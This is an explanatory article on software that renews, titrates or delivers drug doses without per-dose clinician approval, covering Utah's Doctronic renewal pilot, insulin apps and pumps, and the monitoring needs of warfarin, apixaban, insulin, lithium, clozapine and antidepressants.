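# Autonomous AI dosing of drugs that need frequent adjustment

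## What it means for software to decide a dose

Autonomous dosing means software decides how much of a drug a patient takes, or whether the supply continues, and no clinician approves that particular decision before it takes effect. Clinicians have long used dose calculators, but they can ignore a calculator's answer. Some newer software sends its decision directly to the patient, a pharmacy, or a pump on the patient's body.

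The term "dosing" covers three different decisions. Renewal authorises a further supply of a drug at the same dose. Titration changes a dose step by step in response to measurements or symptoms. In closed-loop dosing, a device repeatedly measures the patient, computes a dose and delivers it, without anyone approving each dose.

### Who approves what

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows software from Doctronic, a New York start-up, to renew prescriptions for drugs such as lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet. The software may authorise another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, but it may not start a drug or alter a treatment plan. In the pilot's first phase, a physician approves each renewal. In later phases, physicians review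 renewals after release, and eventually only a sample of them. State and federal law do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to step in, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported that in another Utah pilot, software from Nolla Health now issues first prescriptions, but only for eight acne treatments that patients apply to the skin.

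A doctor treating a woman with type 2 diabetes with insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, expects the dose to change. An app might take in her week's glucose readings on Sunday and tell her to inject 22 units a day instead of 20. One such app, d-Nav, recalculates the dose weekly from current and past readings without a professional's approval, according to NICE's *d-Nav insulin management app for type 2 diabetes* (2022), a briefing from the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how UpDoc, a later app of the same type, divides the work. The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the adjustment rule, and the software computes each instruction from those settings, so the clinician approves a plan rather than each dose. Other dosing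 software requires a physician's review every time. DreaMed Advisor Pro calculates new pump settings for people with type 1 diabetes, which a physician approves, rejects or modifies before anything changes, according to Innolitics' *DreaMed Advisor Pro*, a summary of the FDA record.

Automated insulin delivery is an everyday example of closed-loop dosing, in which a glucose sensor, a pump and an algorithm adjust insulin through the day. According to the FDA's indications statement for one such algorithm, the iLet, the software "autonomously determines and commands" an increase, decrease, maintenance or suspension of background insulin. It makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, and according to Innolitics neither the user nor the clinician determines any insulin dose. The wearer announces each meal and rates it as usual, more than usual or less than usual. Tidepool Loop, a phone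 app that controls a pump, also adjusts background insulin by itself every five minutes, but the wearer has to confirm the extra doses it recommends for correcting high glucose, according to Innolitics.

The interval between decisions matters for safety, as does approval. A pump cannot remove excess insulin it has delivered, but a new reading arrives within minutes and the algorithm can reduce the next delivery. An app that raises a weekly dose too far can correct it using the following week's readings. Renewal software that releases a 90-day supply at the wrong dose gets no measurement unless somebody orders one, and it may not reassess the dose until the next request.

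### One tablet a day

A dose that suited a patient in January can harm the same patient in March, and an invented drug can help show how. A patient swallows 100 mg of it every morning, and for simplicity all of it enters the blood at once. The drug's volume of distribution, a notional volume that links the amount in the body to the concentration in the blood, is 50 litres. The kidneys remove the drug at a rate called clearance, the volume of blood cleared per unit of time, which here is about 35 litres a day.

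The half-life is the time in which the concentration falls by half. StatPearls' *Elimination Half-Life of Drugs*, a reference article for clinicians, gives the formula:

half-life = 0.693 × volume of distribution ÷ clearance

The invented drug has a half-life of one day. On the first morning, a tablet puts 100 mg in the patient's body. By the second morning 50 mg remain, and the next tablet raises the total to 150 mg. After the following tablets the total is 175 mg, then 187.5 mg, then about 194 mg, and it gradually approaches 200 mg. At that level, the patient loses 100 mg between tablets and each tablet replaces it. This balance is called the steady state, and drugs that behave this way effectively reach it after four to five half-lives. The invented drug's concentration in the blood then falls from 4 mg per litre just after each tablet to 2 mg per litre just before the next.

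Whether those numbers are good depends on the therapeutic range. *Drug Half-Life, Steady State, and Recommended Sample Collection Time*, a guide from the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics, defines this as the range of concentrations at which most patients are likely to benefit and unlikely to have toxic effects. In this example, the range is 1.5 to 5 mg per litre, and the patient is well within it.

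At steady state the intake equals the removal, and the removal is clearance multiplied by concentration, so:

average level = daily dose ÷ clearance

That gives 100 ÷ 35, or about 2.9 mg per litre. The average level depends only on the dose and the clearance, not on the volume. If the patient's kidneys lose half their capacity to clear the drug, for example after an infection, the average level will double to 100 ÷ 17.5, or about 5.7 mg per litre. That is above the range, even though the dose has not changed. The half-life also doubles, so the level rises slowly.

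| Days since clearance halved | Highest level that day (mg per litre) | Level just before the next tablet (mg per litre) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| New steady state | 6.8 | 4.8 |

A blood test on the second day would show only half of the eventual rise, so whoever read the result might mistake it for a small overshoot.

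Halving the tablet to 50 mg would bring the average back to 2.9. That correction works for most drugs whose levels laboratories measure, because the level changes in proportion to the dose. Unbound Medicine's *Pharmacokinetic Parameters* gives phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, as an exception because its clearance depends on the dose. Adjusting the dose therefore changes the level disproportionately. According to the same reference, clinicians can predict changes in kidney clearance from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. No routine liver test does this for drugs the liver breaks down, and sharing more data would not close that gap.

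According to StatPearls, the half-life calculation also assumes that the body acts as a single compartment, that the kidneys and liver are healthy, and that no other drugs interact, and clinicians rarely see patients who meet all of these conditions. The calculation gives the direction and rough size of a change, but someone still has to assess the patient.

### An unchanged dose is still a decision

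Renewing a prescription is more than an administrative task, because the right dose can change between renewals. For the invented drug, 100 mg is right the day before the kidneys falter but too much ten days later. Whoever renews 100 mg is assuming that the patient's clearance has not changed, whether or not anyone has checked. Doctronic's proposal to Utah described renewals as repetitive administrative tasks and suggested that regulators could treat them as lower-risk encounters. The state's public account of the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, likewise calls them "the kind of administrative work that often slows down clinics."

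The Office itself ended up close to this view. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it wrote that the question in chronic disease is whether a regimen remains appropriate "at the current dose" as kidney function, blood pressure, mood and other illnesses change. It added that neither a single look at the pharmacy record nor a single conversation with an AI system reliably captures those changes. (Blood pressure and mood are there for a reason: a patient's need for a drug can shift while its level in the blood stays exactly where it was.)

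The pharmacy record is a fill record from Surescripts, a network that tracks which drugs pharmacies dispensed and when. It does not reliably contain kidney tests, blood-pressure readings, new diagnoses or hospital discharge summaries. A doctor may have stopped a drug or changed its dose at a recent visit while the old prescription still looks active. Doctronic's agreement partly covers this by requiring the software to pass the case to a physician if Surescripts holds a more recent prescription with a different dose. This rule misses changes made without a new prescription, such as when a doctor tells a patient over the phone to take half a tablet.

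The software also interviews the patient. The agreement sets out eight steps, from confirming the drug and dose to asking about side effects, other medicines, recent illness and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests. This is useful, and may well be more than a hurried clinic asks. But the software relies on the patient's answers, and patients cannot feel a rise in creatinine. Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril, but the system cannot. Even the symptoms patients notice need interpreting. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that when a patient mentions a headache or a rash at renewal, a clinician evaluates whether the drug is responsible.

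Defenders of the pilot make a good point that people often renew prescriptions on no better information. The Office's memorandum cites covering clinicians who work through queues of requests with little review of recent tests, and pharmacists in most states who may extend a supply on the dispensing history alone. These examples bear on whether the software is worse than current practice, but renewal is still a dosing decision rather than a clerical task, and the examples suggest that people often make it half-informed too. The Office conceded that the comparison is incomplete, because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know the history. Device regulation more readily treats keeping a dose unchanged as a dosing decision. The iLet's indications list "maintenance" of a dose alongside increases and decreases as commands.

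### Rules, learned models and language models

"AI" is a loose term for the software that decides doses in these products. The oldest kind follows a fixed rule written by a person. For example, it might average the last few morning glucose readings, compare the result with the target, and add two units of insulin if the average is high, without ever exceeding a maximum dose. Engineers call this software "deterministic" because the same readings always produce the same dose, and a clinician can check the rule on paper.

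Developers build a learned model by fitting it to data. They might use the records of thousands of past patients, so that the model predicts a dose from age, weight and test results, and it may contain no rule that a clinician could read and dispute. This differs from adaptation, in which an algorithm tunes itself to one wearer using equations that an engineer chose. The iLet's makers call it adaptive. Innolitics, in a commentary on the device's FDA document, found no explicit mention of machine learning and noted that traditional control algorithms could do the same job, so the iLet does not prove that learned models already dose patients. Doctronic uses image recognition, a typical job for a learned model, to read the drug and dose from a photograph of the patient's label or pill bottle.

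UpDoc and Doctronic both use generative AI to talk to patients, but they give it very different amounts of authority. In UpDoc, a language model, trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply, conducts the conversation, while a locked, deterministic algorithm sets the insulin dose, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. Under the FDA summary, the company may update the app in several agreed ways, but the dosing logic must stay deterministic. The summary lists no clinical study. The clearance rests on the app's equivalence to d-Nav, software documentation and tests of whether people could use the app safely.

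A deterministic rule always computes the same dose from the same inputs, but that dose can still be wrong. Patients can report their readings to UpDoc by voice or text. If the conversational part were to record a glucose of 70 as 170, the rule would compute a dose based on 170.

Doctronic's agreement does not require a deterministic rule to make the final decision. It describes a "multi-agent" system (several AI programs that divide up a task) that interviews the patient and then applies clinical guidelines to decide whether renewal is appropriate. Another language model reviews the conversations. The system must also follow fixed rules, including a formulary (the list of drugs the service may renew) and a ban on controlled substances. It is rather odd that a system built on generative AI may conclude that last year's blood-pressure dose is still right when a language model may not change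 an insulin dose by two units. This makes some sense, because an insulin rule needs only a few numbers, while a renewal depends on an untidy history that fixed rules handle poorly. The difference in regulators probably explains as much, since the FDA examined UpDoc as a medical device and Doctronic operates under a state waiver.

### The wrong dose and the missing dose

All of this software can fail by giving a wrong dose, such as continuing the same tablets after the patient's kidneys have weakened, or by withholding a dose the patient needs. If the software refuses to renew the invented drug and the tablets run out, the drug level falls below the therapeutic range about ten hours after the first missed tablet, and the drug is almost gone within four or five days. Medical Economics (2026) reported that someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment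 may skip doses and face a higher risk of stroke or heart attack. A closed-loop pump can make both errors in one afternoon, by delivering too much insulin after lunch and then suspending it for too long.

Utah's case for its pilot relies on the harm from missed doses. The Office's memorandum cites an estimate that associates about 125,000 American deaths a year with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. The estimate doesn't show how many deaths faster renewals would prevent, because it is only an association and people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. It does establish that refusing a renewal is not automatically the safe option. Requiring a recent kidney test before each release protects patients whose kidneys are failing, but patients who cannot get to a laboratory go without tablets. Passing the case to a clinician avoids that choice only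 if the clinician answers before the patient runs out.

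## Why anticoagulants, insulin and some psychiatric drugs need frequent dose review

The risk of renewing a prescription without reassessing the patient depends on the drug. Many people take the same statin tablet for cholesterol for years, and the right dose hardly changes. Anticoagulants (drugs that slow blood clotting), insulin and a few psychiatric drugs need more frequent review, because a course of antibiotics, a stomach bug, a skipped lunch or stopping smoking can make last month's dose too high or too low. Warfarin and lithium also have a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that the harmful dose is close to the effective one.

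### What emergency departments record

The best national figures on drug harm outside hospital come from a surveillance system in American emergency departments. It uses a probability sample of hospitals with at least six beds and a 24-hour emergency department. Trained coders in those hospitals identify visits in which a drug did harm, and statisticians weight the cases to produce national estimates, according to the *National Electronic Injury Surveillance System Cooperative Adverse Drug Event Surveillance Project*, a description from the federal health office ODPHP.

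Budnitz, Shehab and colleagues (2021), in *US Emergency Department Visits Attributed to Medication Harms, 2017-2019*, analysed 96,925 cases from 60 emergency departments. They estimated that there were 6.1 visits for medication harms a year for every 1,000 Americans, and that 38.6% of these visits led to a hospital admission. The rate was 12.1 per 1,000 among people aged 65 or older and 5.0 among younger people. In the older group, anticoagulants taken as treatment accounted for 4.5 visits per 1,000 and diabetes drugs for 1.8, together about half of the total. These national estimates are rough because they are based on 60 hospitals, and the 95% confidence interval for the anticoagulant estimate is 2.3 to 6.7.

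An earlier round of the same surveillance, based on 42,585 cases from 58 departments in 2013 and 2014, gives shares for individual drugs. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, publishes what appear to be newer shares for three drug classes in *FastStats*. It does not give the years they cover, but its total of more than 1.5 million visits a year is higher than the roughly 1.3 million that the 2013–14 rate implies.

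| Drug or class | Share of visits, 2013–14 | Share in CDC's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Anticoagulants | 17.6% | 21% |
| Warfarin alone | 15.1% | not given |
| Diabetes drugs | 13.3% | 14% |
| Insulin alone | 10.7% | not given |
| Antibiotics | 16.1% | 13% |
| Antipsychotics | 2.7% | not given |
| Antidepressants | 2.6% | not given |

A drug's large share of visits partly reflects how many people take it. Earlier research that adjusted for this still found more visits per prescription for anticoagulants and diabetes drugs than for most others. Antibiotics rank beside them for a different reason. About four in five visits for antibiotics alone involve allergic reactions, according to CDC's *Adverse Drug Events from Specific Medicines*, and a smaller dose would not prevent most of those. Most visits for anticoagulants and diabetes drugs involve too much of the intended effect. In 2013–14, about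 79% of visits for anticoagulants alone involved bleeding, and about 90% of visits for diabetes drugs alone involved low blood sugar.

Coders found a documented medication error in only about one in ten visits. Some errors surely went unrecorded, but the figure fits the idea that correctly prescribed and dispensed drugs can still harm patients.

Among older patients, warfarin accounted for 17.3% of visits in 2004–05, according to *Risk of Hospitalization Associated with Cardiovascular Medications in the Elderly Italian Population*, which summarises the American studies, and 32% in 2013–14, according to CDC. This trend is harder to interpret because more people were taking anticoagulants by then, and the coders had also received extra training after they were found to be missing anticoagulant cases.

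The system also undercounts harm. It misses patients treated at other clinics, and emergency doctors may not recognise the effects of long-term use (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2006). The 2013–14 round also left out deaths, self-harm, drug withdrawal and treatment failure, so its figures exclude a stroke caused by running out of an anticoagulant or a manic relapse after missed lithium. The low shares for psychiatric drugs are therefore weak evidence that these drugs are easy to manage, and lithium and clozapine have no separate figures.

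### Warfarin: the test result lags the dose

Warfarin works indirectly. The liver needs vitamin K to make four of the proteins that clot blood, known as factors II, VII, IX and X, and warfarin stops the body from recycling the vitamin. Factors already in the blood go on working until they decay. A 2005 label for Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, on FDA's website gives their half-lives as 60 hours for factor II, 4 to 6 hours for VII, 24 hours for IX and 48 to 72 hours for X. If the liver stopped making them altogether, the blood would still contain these proportions of the original amounts:

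| Clotting factor | After 1 day | After 3 days | After 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| VII | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |
| IX | 50% | 13% | 3% |
| X | 76% | 44% | 25% |
| II | 76% | 44% | 25% |

(The figures use the middle of each range. A real dose of warfarin only slows production, so the factors fall less far and then level off.)

Clinicians track the effect with the international normalised ratio (INR), a blood test that compares the patient's clotting time with normal. Without an anticoagulant, the INR is about 1. The usual target is 2 to 3 for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. In a new patient the INR starts to rise within a day or two, mainly because factor VII has gone. Protection against clots depends more on factor II, most of which may still be in the blood, so an INR of 2 on the second day overstates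 how well protected the patient is.

Later dose changes are just as slow to take effect. The peak effect may not come until 72 to 96 hours after a dose, according to the label text on DrugCentral, and MedPath gives the duration of a single dose as 2 to 5 days. Suppose software raises a patient's daily dose from 5 mg to 6 mg on Monday because the INR is 1.7. On Wednesday the INR is 1.8, so it raises the dose to 7 mg. Neither increase has had its full effect yet, and by the following week the INR may be well above 3. More frequent testing does not solve this by itself, because the dosing rule must also account for the remaining effect of earlier changes.

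Patients also differ in how much warfarin they need. The liver breaks down the more potent half of the drug with the enzyme CYP2C9, and some people inherit slower versions of it. A pooled analysis of nine studies with 2,775 patients, reported in a product document hosted by Health Canada, found that carriers of the *2 variant needed 17% less warfarin than people with two normal copies, and carriers of *3 needed 37% less. If the usual dose were 5 mg a day, those carriers would need a little over 4 mg and a little over 3 mg, respectively. Almost all of the patients were white, so the percentages may not apply to everyone. Genes do not change between renewals, so they matter most when a patient starts the drug.

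The warfarin dose a patient needs changes with diet and illness. Leafy vegetables are high in vitamin K, so a patient who starts eating far more of them will need more warfarin. Diarrhoea, poor nutrition and liver disorders raise the INR, according to GlobalRPh's copy of the label. A patient who spends four days in bed with a stomach infection and hardly eats may take every tablet correctly and still end up with blood that clots too slowly. Liver disease affects the INR in two ways, because the liver both makes the clotting factors and breaks down warfarin.

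Antibiotics are probably the most common cause of unexpected changes in warfarin's effect. Some of them, including metronidazole and co-trimoxazole, slow the enzyme CYP2C9, so warfarin accumulates. Antibiotics can also kill gut bacteria that supply some vitamin K, and the infection itself may reduce the patient's appetite and so their intake of the vitamin. Rifampicin, which treats tuberculosis, has the opposite effect because it makes the liver produce more of the enzymes that break down warfarin. When the course ends, the change reverses over days or weeks, so a dose that a clinician adjusted during the infection is no longer right.

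Clinicians check the INR of patients on warfarin daily after the first dose until it settles in the therapeutic range, then every 1 to 4 weeks, according to NDCList's *FDA Label for Warfarin Sodium*. They should also test whenever the patient starts or stops another medicine or takes one irregularly. For patients on long-term treatment for clots in the veins, the American Society of Hematology's 2018 guideline suggests a longer interval of 6 to 12 weeks while the results stay stable.

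Too much warfarin causes bleeding, which can be fatal if it occurs in the brain or gut. The risk is higher when the INR is above 4 or has varied widely, and in people who are 65 or older or have kidney impairment, according to PrescriberPoint's *Warfarin Sodium Prescribing Information*. Bleeding is also more likely in the first month of treatment. Too little warfarin leaves the patient at risk of the stroke or clot it was prescribed to prevent.

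### Apixaban and rivaroxaban: no INR, but a kidney test

Many patients now take apixaban or rivaroxaban instead. These newer drugs, called direct oral anticoagulants, block a clotting factor directly rather than through vitamin K. They take effect within hours and wear off within a day or two of the last tablet. Vitamin K in the diet doesn't affect them, although patients have to take the larger rivaroxaban tablets with food to absorb them properly. Doctors prescribe fixed doses and do not order routine INRs, which respond unreliably to these drugs. Laboratories can measure the drug's activity in the blood, but nobody has established a target range, so hospitals mostly keep that test for emergencies.

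The fixed dose still depends on the patient. Under apixaban's US label, the standard dose in atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day. It falls to 2.5 mg twice a day if the patient meets at least two of three criteria:

- age 80 or older
- body weight of 60 kg or less
- serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more

A hypothetical 81-year-old woman weighs 68 kg and has a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL in January. In March, after a chest infection and two weeks of eating and drinking poorly, it is 1.6. Rivaroxaban's label bases the dose for atrial fibrillation on creatinine clearance, which doctors estimate from age, weight, sex and creatinine with the Cockcroft–Gault formula. The dose is 20 mg a day if clearance is above 50 mL per minute, and 15 mg if it is 50 or less.

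| | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 80 or older | yes | yes |
| Weighs 60 kg or less | no | no |
| Creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | no (1.1) | yes (1.6) |
| Apixaban dose | 5 mg twice a day | 2.5 mg twice a day |
| Estimated creatinine clearance | 43 mL per minute | 30 mL per minute |
| Rivaroxaban dose | 15 mg once a day | 15 mg once a day |

The same decline halves her apixaban dose but doesn't change a rivaroxaban dose. If someone renewed her apixaban in March based on the January result, she would receive twice the labeled dose. The recommended dose can also change without any illness. A man of 79 with a stable creatinine of 1.6 should take 5 mg, but when he turns 80 the dose drops to 2.5 mg.

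A week on 5 mg would probably do the woman no harm. The kidneys account for only about 27% of apixaban's clearance, so halving their function would raise the average level by about 16% if nothing else changed. The same loss doubled the level of the invented drug in the earlier example, which only the kidneys removed. Several months on 5 mg would worry a doctor more, because her age and her kidneys both raise her risk of bleeding. A sensible doctor would also repeat the creatinine test before changing the dose, since creatinine lags behind kidney function by a day or two and may return to 1.1 once she recovers, in which case 2.5 mg would be too little.

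Clinicians make that second mistake often enough that a 2026 review, *Anticoagulation Stewardship in the Era of Practice-Changing Evidence*, singles it out. The review lists apixaban doses that prescribers reduced based on only one criterion, along with missed drug interactions and changes in kidney function that nobody checked against the prescription. It attributes much of the harm in hospital practice to small mismatches like these, which accumulate as a patient's condition changes, rather than to obvious blunders.

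Both drugs have fewer interactions than warfarin, but the interactions still matter. Ritonavir, an antiviral, and ketoconazole, an antifungal, raise the level of both drugs. Rifampicin, the epilepsy drug carbamazepine and the herbal remedy St John's wort lower it. Without a routine blood test, the patient and doctor get no warning before a bleed or a clot. The European Heart Rhythm Association's 2021 practical guide recommends a kidney test at least once a year, every six months for patients who are frail or aged 75 or older, and more often when kidney function is poor. For clearance of 60 or below, its rule of thumb is to divide the clearance by ten to get the number of months between tests. The woman in the example would need a test about every four months in January and every three in March, plus one during the chest infection.

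Bleeding from oral anticoagulants led to about 235,000 emergency visits in the United States in 2017, according to the CDC, and direct oral anticoagulants contributed to about 40% of them. Switching to these drugs, which do not need routine INR monitoring, has therefore not made bleeding rare. The 40% figure does not show whether they are safer than warfarin, because it does not account for how many people were taking each.

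### Insulin: the need changes within hours

The right dose of insulin can change between breakfast and lunch. In people without diabetes, the body releases insulin in response to glucose and stops when glucose falls, but injected insulin keeps working even if glucose falls. Rapid-acting insulin begins to work in about 15 minutes, peaks after about an hour and lasts three to five hours. Long-acting insulin, which covers the background need between meals and overnight, lasts about a day.

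A person with type 1 diabetes might need one unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, and one extra unit might lower their glucose by 40 mg/dL. Suppose their glucose is 120 mg/dL and they inject 6 units, the right dose for the 60 g of carbohydrate they plan to eat. If they then eat only 40 g, they have taken two units too many, and their glucose falls towards 120 − 80, or 40 mg/dL. Anything below 70 is low, and at 40 many people become confused or pass out.

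CDC figures suggest that many emergencies begin this way. Between 2007 and 2011, low blood sugar from insulin, together with errors in taking it, caused nearly 100,000 emergency visits a year. Nearly two-thirds of the patients had severe symptoms such as seizures or loss of consciousness. Where the records gave a cause, almost half of the cases involved a problem with a meal, such as injecting and then not eating soon enough. In nearly a quarter, the patient had taken the wrong insulin, most often by confusing a rapid-acting product with a long-acting one. Dosing software could recommend the right number of units in both situations without preventing the emergency. People aged 80 or older were more than twice as likely as those aged 45 to 64 to make such a visit, and nearly five times as likely to need admission.

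Other influences work over hours or days:

- **Exercise** lets muscles take up glucose with less insulin. The effect can last into the next day, so a long afternoon walk can cause a low at three in the morning.
- **Infection** raises stress hormones, which raise glucose, so most people need more insulin. But a patient who is vomiting and cannot eat may need less mealtime insulin. People with type 1 diabetes still need background insulin, because without it their blood can turn dangerously acidic within a day, a condition called ketoacidosis.
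- **Steroid tablets** such as prednisolone raise glucose sharply. After a morning tablet, the rise comes mostly in the afternoon and evening and fades overnight. Adding long-acting insulin at bedtime to deal with high evening readings can therefore cause a low before breakfast. When the steroid course ends, the extra need disappears within days.
- **Kidney failure** slows the removal of insulin, and failing kidneys also release less glucose into the blood. Someone whose kidneys are deteriorating may have more and more lows on a dose that suited them for years.

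A weekly titration app can follow a slow decline in kidney function reasonably well, because the effect shows up in morning glucose readings, but it is too slow for a five-day steroid course, which may be over by the second adjustment. The app would then raise the insulin dose just as the patient's need fell. A closed-loop pump can react in time to many of these changes, but only after glucose changes.

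Patients who inject insulin at meals usually check their glucose before eating and at bedtime, or wear a sensor that takes a reading every few minutes. Clinicians also order HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months. The American Diabetes Association recommends it at least twice a year for people who are meeting their targets, and every three months for those who are not or whose treatment has changed. HbA1c can't be used to set the next day's dose because it doesn't show how much glucose varies. A patient who swings between 50 and 250 mg/dL can have the same average as one who stays close to 150, but is much more likely to need emergency care.

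### Lithium: a drug the kidneys treat like salt

Lithium is a salt that steadies mood in bipolar disorder, an illness with episodes of mania (abnormally high energy and mood) and depression. The kidneys remove almost all of it, and the liver does not break it down. Most patients do well at a blood level between about 0.6 and 1.0 mmol per litre, measured 12 hours after the last dose. Signs of poisoning are common above 1.5 mmol per litre, and older people can develop them at levels within the usual target range.

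The kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium, filtering it out of the blood and then reabsorbing most of it. When the body is short of water or salt, they reabsorb more sodium to preserve fluid, and more lithium with it. Hot weather, a crash diet, a fever or diarrhoea can therefore raise the lithium level even if the dose stays the same. If clearance halves, a level of 0.8 mmol/L rises towards 1.6 mmol/L over the following days.

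Three groups of common drugs can do the same:

- Thiazide diuretics, which treat high blood pressure, make the kidneys lose sodium. The kidneys respond by taking back more sodium, and more lithium, at an earlier stage.
- NSAIDs, the family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen and naproxen, reduce blood flow through the kidneys and the amount of lithium they remove.
- ACE inhibitors, the group that includes lisinopril, lower the pressure that drives filtration. The level sometimes takes several weeks to rise, so a test a few days after the first tablet can be falsely reassuring.

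A pharmacy's fill record would show the thiazide and the ACE inhibitor, but it would usually miss the ibuprofen because people buy it in supermarkets. Doctors can adjust the lithium dose to suit someone who also takes lisinopril every day, but problems arise when either drug changes. If that patient runs out of lisinopril for a month, their lithium level may fall, bringing them closer to a relapse, and it will rise again when they restart lisinopril. A renewal service that handled only the blood-pressure tablet would therefore still affect the patient's lithium level.

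Lithium poisoning starts with a coarse tremor, nausea, diarrhoea and unsteadiness, and can progress to slurred speech, confusion, seizures and coma. Some survivors have permanent damage to the part of the brain that controls balance. Diarrhoea can also make the poisoning worse, because it causes dehydration, which makes the kidneys retain more lithium. A patient may reasonably mistake the early symptoms for a stomach bug, keep taking the tablets, and report a stomach bug when asked about side effects.

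NICE's guideline on bipolar disorder recommends measuring the blood lithium level one week after the first dose and one week after every dose change, until the level is stable. Clinicians then test every three months for the first year. After that they can test every six months, but they continue testing every three months for older people, those taking interacting drugs, those at risk of kidney or thyroid problems, and those whose last level was 0.8 mmol/L or higher. They also check kidney function, thyroid function and calcium every six months, because long-term lithium use can damage the organs these tests monitor, and damaged kidneys remove less lithium.

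### Clozapine: a count for one danger, a level for another

Clozapine is an antipsychotic that can help people with schizophrenia when other drugs have not. It is hard to start, risky to restart and sensitive to changes in the patient's habits.

Under the US label, patients start clozapine at 12.5 mg once or twice a day. The doctor then raises the daily dose by 25 to 50 mg a day if the patient tolerates it, aiming for 300 to 450 mg a day by the end of the second week. Larger first doses can make blood pressure collapse or the heart slow dangerously. The body adapts to these effects but loses the adaptation quickly, so a patient who has missed two days or more should restart at 12.5 mg once or twice a day. The doctor may be able to increase the dose faster the second time.

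Renewing a prescription at the same dose can therefore be unsafe. Someone on 400 mg a day who runs out on a Friday and collects a new supply on Tuesday needs a first dose of 12.5 mg. The fill record might show that the supply was late, but not whether the patient had spare tablets at home, which determines the safe dose.

Tobacco smoke makes the liver produce more CYP1A2, the enzyme that removes most clozapine, so heavy smokers need a larger dose. When they stop smoking, the enzyme falls back over a week or so and the clozapine level rises, often by about half. Nicotine patches do not prevent this, because other chemicals in the smoke raise the enzyme. The clozapine level often rises this way when a patient enters a smoke-free hospital, then falls when they go home and start smoking again. Infections can also raise the level within days, because inflammation suppresses the same enzyme. Ciprofloxacin,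 an antibiotic that a doctor might prescribe for the infection, can do the same. High levels cause heavy sedation, severe constipation and seizures.

The blood test that most people connect with clozapine is the absolute neutrophil count (ANC), which detects neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells called neutrophils, and does not measure the drug's level. Clozapine causes severe neutropenia in a small minority of patients, and it can lead to fatal infections. Neutropenia does not depend closely on dose, so the count can be normal when the clozapine level is toxic, or very low when the level is safe. A fever may be a sign of neutropenia, of an ordinary infection that is pushing the clozapine level up, or of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that clozapine can cause in the first weeks. Doctors need different tests on the same day to tell these apart.

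The US schedule for clozapine has been a blood count every week for the first six months, every two weeks for the next six and every month after that. A national safety programme, the risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), enforced this schedule until 2025. Patients' results went into a database, and pharmacists had to check the count before dispensing the drug, according to Powers Health's *FDA makes access to clozapine easier for patients with schizophrenia* (2025). The FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part on 24 February 2025, according to its *Information on Clozapine* (2025), and formally removed the programme on 13 June.

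The agency still recommends the counts. FDA (2025) based the change on a review of 20 years of data from several health systems, which found that the risk is greatest in the first 18 weeks and never reaches zero. The review also found that prescribers understand the danger much better than they did when clozapine came to market in 1989. Most of the agency's outside advisers agreed that monitoring should continue but no longer saw a need to report the results to a central programme. Patients and caregivers had told them that the paperwork sometimes kept people from getting the drug.

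That argument is good when applied to human prescribers, but less reassuring for automated renewal. The REMS required a recent test result on file before any clozapine was supplied, and the agency dropped it on the understanding that prescribers would keep ordering and reading the tests. As the American Society of Clinical Psychopharmacology (ASCP) noted, pharmacies can now dispense clozapine without knowing the patient's neutrophil count. A clozapine entry in a fill record therefore no longer implies that somebody has seen a count.

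### Antidepressants: no blood test for mood

Antidepressants such as sertraline are less toxic than lithium or clozapine and have a wider range of safe doses. They are still hard to review because no blood test shows whether a patient's depression is lifting, or whether the patient is becoming manic or thinking about suicide. Some tests are useful, such as a sodium level in an older person who becomes confused or an ECG for someone on a high dose of citalopram, but they detect only side effects.

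Antidepressants take several weeks to work, and young people face a higher risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviour early in treatment. The US label carries a boxed warning, the strongest type, based on pooled placebo-controlled trials. For every 1,000 patients under 18, about 14 more had suicidal thoughts or behaviour on an antidepressant than on placebo. There were about 5 more per 1,000 at ages 18 to 24, and about 6 fewer per 1,000 at ages 65 and over. Doctors should watch patients most closely in the first few months and whenever the dose is raised or lowered. NICE's guideline on depression recommends a first review within two weeks in most cases, and after one week for people aged 18 to 25 or anyone whose suicide risk is a concern.

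Stopping an antidepressant abruptly can also cause symptoms. With paroxetine or venlafaxine, two or three missed days can bring on dizziness, nausea, irritability and sensations like small electric shocks. Patients and doctors can mistake this for the depression returning, and may then raise the dose unnecessarily. Many antidepressants also make platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, less sticky, so a patient who takes one with warfarin bleeds more easily. A warfarin clinic could easily miss this interaction because the INR may stay on target.

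Clinicians often follow progress with a questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about the past two weeks and gives a score from 0 to 27. Software can easily collect the answers and could adjust a dose in response, much as an insulin app uses morning glucose. Unlike a glucose reading, though, the score depends on how patients see themselves and what they are willing to admit. The ninth question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, and a patient who fears losing their prescription or being hospitalized has a reason to answer "not at all."

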